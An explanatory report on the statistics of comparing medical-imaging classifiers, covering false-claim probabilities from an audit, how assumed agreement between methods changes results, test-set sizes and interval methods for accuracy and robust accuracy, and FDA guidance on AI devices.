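Christodoulou and colleagues use random draws to estimate the probability that p₁ ≤ p₂ because they consider the integral intractable. But this probability can be calculated directly, because it equals the chance of at least x₁ + 1 heads in x₁ + x₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin. Here that means at least 41 heads in 76 tosses, which has a probability of 28%.

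The next table repeats the calculation for larger test sets and for a lead of two points (76% against 74%), with the same congruence.

| Test images | Lead of 1 point | Lead of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 6% |
| 2,000 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 4,000 | 5% | Below 0.1% |

This agrees with the audit's own simulations, in which supporting a one-point gain required a test set of at least 4,000 images, eight times the median size. That figure applies to a paper that has measured a lead of exactly one point. If the true lead is one point, about half of test sets of 4,000 images will show a smaller lead and fail to support the claim. Detecting a true one-point lead 80% of the time requires about 11,800 images, according to the sample-size formula given earlier and with disagreement on 15% of images, as in this example.

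With a false-claim probability of 28%, A is still more likely than not to be better. The probability can't exceed 50%, because A scored higher. The audit therefore shows that most of the papers lacked good evidence for their claims, not that most of the claims were wrong.

The 5% limit is also fairly lenient. The coin-toss rule is almost the same as a one-sided McNemar's test, so a false-claim probability of 5% corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.10. In the invented comparison on the Guangzhou test set, where only A was right on 60 images and only B on 42, the false-claim probability is 3.8%, although the two-sided p-value is 0.07.

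### How far the result depends on the assumed congruence

Congruence cannot take just any value. If A's accuracy is p_A and B's is p_B, it must satisfy

p_A + p_B − 1 ≤ congruence ≤ min(p_A, p_B)

The lower limit applies because two accurate methods must be right on many of the same images, and the upper limit because the number of images both methods get right can't exceed the number the worse one gets right. When an assumed value fell outside these limits for a paper, Christodoulou and colleagues replaced it with the nearest limit.

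They repeated the audit with the lower and upper quartiles of congruence and report that its conclusions held. For a single paper, however, the choice of congruence value can make a very large difference. The table shows the results with all three values for the example of 75% against 74% on 500 images.

| Assumed congruence | Value within the limits | Only A right | Only B right | Probability of a false claim |
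|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.49 | 130 | 125 | 38% |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 40 | 35 | 28% |
| 0.83 | 0.74 | 5 | 0 | 1.6% |

The first and last rows are unrealistic. In the first, the two methods never misclassify the same image, although some medical images are hard for any network. In the last, B is never right where A is wrong, which would be surprising for two separately trained networks.

The median congruence of 0.67 is also too low for accurate classifiers. Two methods with accuracies of 90% and 89% must have a congruence of at least 0.79, so the audit's rule raises the value to this minimum, which again implies that the methods never misclassify the same image. On 500 images, this gives a false-claim probability of 31%, compared with 23% at a more plausible congruence of 0.85. The rule probably overstates the risk for papers with high accuracies.

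The overall finding still holds for typical papers despite this objection, because a lead of five images is so small. The probability of a false claim stays below 5% only if B alone is right on at most one image, and few pairs of methods can agree that closely. If B alone is right on two images and A alone on seven, the probability is already 5.5%.

The audit's sample is also small. Only 43 of the 126 classification papers reported the details needed for the calculation, which were a separate test set, its size and accuracies for at least two methods. The headline figures of 86% and 58% correspond to 37 and 25 papers. If these papers are a random sample of the field, the Wilson intervals are 73% to 93% and 43% to 72%. But papers that report such details may be more careful than average.

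Christodoulou and colleagues used images from several existing collections, including CheXpert, to estimate congruence, but they describe the resulting data set as private. Their code is public, but they keep their paper-by-paper data confidential to protect individual reputations, so outsiders can repeat the calculation but not the whole audit.

The calculation accounts only for chance in which images were sampled for the test set. It assumes that those images are independent and that nobody used them to choose the winning method. Christodoulou and colleagues name repeated testing on the same images and leakage of test information into training as two major causes of false claims, but the formula accounts for neither. In papers with these faults, the risk of a false claim is higher than the calculated risk.

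### Applying the calculation to defences

The audit did not single out papers on adversarial robustness, so it gives no false-claim rate for them. The calculation also works for robust accuracy, because each attacked image is still classified correctly or incorrectly, but it assumes that the attack is equally close to the worst case for both defences. If the attack is weaker against one of them, the calculated probability applies to a lead that the attack created.

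A reader also needs a congruence value for attacked images, and 0.67 is often too high to be possible. If one defence classifies only 30% of images correctly under attack, both defences can be correct on at most 30%. The audit's rule would then set congruence to its upper limit, which makes the leading defence look almost certain to be better.

Suppose defence A classifies 187 of 624 attacked radiographs correctly (30.0%) and defence B classifies 169 correctly (27.1%). A leads by 18 images, as in the earlier invented comparison, but the congruence, the share of images both defences classify correctly, could be anything from 0 to 0.27.

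| Assumption about agreement | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Probability of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is right only where A is (the audit's rule) | 169 | 18 | 0 | About 2 in a million |
| Results correlated at 0.5 | 114 | 73 | 55 | 6% |
| Results unrelated | 51 | 136 | 118 | 13% |
| Never right on the same image | 0 | 187 | 169 | 17% |

The two middle rows cover the realistic range for most pairs of defences, and the false-claim probability is above 5% in both. Copying the audit's procedure without changing the congruence would not have shown this.

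Two defences may agree more or less often under attack than on clean images. Whether an attack changes an image's predicted label depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between labels. Two versions of adversarial training may well place that boundary close to the same images, so they would tend to fail together. An adversarially trained network and a denoiser protect images in different ways, so their failures may be nearly unrelated. Defences that draw random numbers at test time should agree even less, because the result for one image can change between runs.

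Neither audit measured any of this. Researchers who develop defences could do so cheaply by publishing each defence's result for every attacked test image.

### Test set sizes for reliable intervals

A false-claim probability concerns a comparison of two methods. To assess the accuracy of a single method, researchers need a confidence interval that is both reliable and narrow. The first section cites André and colleagues' rule of thumb of 250 images for a 10-point interval. They measured the reliability and width of confidence intervals across 12 classification and 12 segmentation tasks, with 19 trained models for each group.

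They could not check intervals directly against real patients, because nobody knows a model's true accuracy in the whole population. Instead, they built artificial populations:

1. Take one model's raw outputs on the test images of one task and fit a smooth distribution to them.
2. Treat this distribution as the whole population, so that the model's true accuracy, AUC or other measure is known.
3. Draw 10,000 artificial test sets of a given size and compute a confidence interval from each.
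4. Record the coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and the average width.

The classification experiments used test sets of 10 to 250 images, and up to 5,000 for some measures. They used fewer artificial test sets at the largest sizes to save computing time. A good 95% confidence interval should have coverage close to 95%.

The table gives the sizes needed in a typical case. The last row uses a segmentation measure, the average distance between the network's outline and the expert's.

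| Measure | Images for a coverage of at least 92.5% | Images for an interval 5 points wide |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice overlap | About 25 | About 250 |
| AUC | About 25 | More than 1,000 |
| Balanced accuracy | About 50 | About 1,000 |
| Average surface distance | About 75 | Not comparable |

With 10 test images, some confidence interval methods come close to the right coverage for accuracy, but the typical interval is about 50 points wide, which is too wide to be useful. A quarter of the combinations of segmentation model and task need fewer than 50 images for an interval 5 points wide, while some classification studies need thousands.

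Confidence intervals for accuracy reach a coverage of about 94% with roughly 50 images. Intervals for balanced accuracy require about 150 to reach the same coverage, because balanced accuracy averages over classes and so gives a class with few images as much weight as a class with many.

Robust accuracy is a proportion, so the standard formula gives the width of its confidence interval. An interval 5 percentage points wide requires about 980 test images at an accuracy of 80% and about 1,540 at 50%, a level to which attacks often reduce it. The test sets of 156, 202 and 624 images in the earlier sections are too small for an interval this narrow at either accuracy.

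### Choosing an interval method

André and colleagues compared standard confidence interval formulas, such as Wilson's, with three forms of the bootstrap, which recalculates the measure on many random resamples of the test images. The percentile bootstrap takes the middle 95% of the recalculated values as the interval. The basic bootstrap reflects that interval around the measured value, so a long tail on one side moves to the other. The BCa bootstrap shifts the ends of the percentile interval to correct for bias and skew.

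They condensed their results into a decision tree. For a classification study, it takes into account the following, in this order:

1. how the measure combines the classes, by pooling all images or by averaging class results
2. which measure the study reports
3. how many test images there are

Each branch ends in the methods that performed acceptably under that branch's conditions. A method received full approval if its typical coverage was at least 92% and its coverage in unfavourable cases was at least 90%. It received a warning if it met only the first threshold, and it was rejected if its typical coverage was below 92%. André and colleagues then merged similar branches to keep the number of methods small, but never upgraded a method from a warning to full approval.

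The results behind the classification branches favour these choices:

| Measure and test set | Method with the better coverage |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, up to about 25 images | Wilson interval |
| Accuracy, more images | Wilson interval, with percentile bootstrap almost as good |
| AUC or F1 score, small test set | BCa bootstrap |
| Most measures, larger test sets | Percentile bootstrap |
| Average precision, averaged over classes | Basic bootstrap |

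Average precision summarises the share of positive predictions that are correct as the threshold varies. The basic bootstrap did worse than the other forms in almost all other cases. BCa, the default in the widely used Python library SciPy, usually works well but fails badly for medians. Bounds that hold for any distribution, such as Hoeffding's, are safe, but they typically gave segmentation intervals over three times as wide as the usual ones.

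For robust accuracy, Wilson's interval is safer than the bootstrap percentile interval or the standard Wald interval, whatever the size of the test set. If an attack makes the classifier mislabel every test image, every bootstrap sample also has an accuracy of zero, and both of those intervals shrink to a single point.

No confidence interval method is reliable when a class hardly appears in the test set. In one task, 98% of the images belonged to one class. For 13 of the 19 models on that task, the nominal 95% bootstrap interval for balanced accuracy contained the true value only 8% to 50% of the time. A sample of 50 images from such a population has a 36% chance of including none from the rare class, and resampling can't add the missing class. The test set of 202 CheXpert radiographs poses a similar problem because only seven of them (3.5%) show pneumothorax.

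André and colleagues assumed that images were independent and left the case of several images per patient to a separate study. Their artificial populations only approximate real ones, although their findings changed little when they fitted the distributions in other ways.

Confidence intervals are quick to compute, so computing time does not justify omitting them. On a 2021 laptop, a bootstrap with 9,999 resamples took about five seconds for accuracy on 1,000 images. For robust accuracy, researchers run the attack only once and resample the stored results.

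### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

No rule requires conference papers to report confidence intervals, but companies that want to sell a medical device in the United States have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's main guidance on devices that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. The agency announced it in January 2025, labels it "Draft – Not for Implementation" and describes its recommendations as nonbinding. Taylor (2026) reported in October 2026, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the agency has made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027.

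André and colleagues write that the FDA requires companies to report confidence intervals, but they cite this draft, so "recommends" would be more accurate. A guide by Blue Goat Cyber, a security vendor, also lists performance measures with confidence intervals among the contents of a submission. The recommendation is older than the draft, since the 2024 audit cites FDA guidance from 2007 and 2019 that says the same.

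According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the draft also calls for separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and imaging equipment, among other factors. This makes the shortage of test images worse. At 74% accuracy, the margin of error is ±3.4 percentage points with 624 images, but ±6.9 for a subgroup with a quarter of them.

The FDA's final guidance on security, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), covers device design, labelling and the documents that manufacturers should submit before sale. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that it replaced a June 2025 version and that the revisions include alignment with new quality management rules. Its recommendations are not binding either, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026). However, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic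 Act binds manufacturers whose products meet the definition of a cyber device.

Blue Goat Cyber advises manufacturers to assess AI-specific threats under the final cybersecurity guidance. Its first example is data poisoning, which corrupts a network's training images. A manufacturer that has ruled out data poisoning still has to test whether small changes to a patient's image can fool the trained network.
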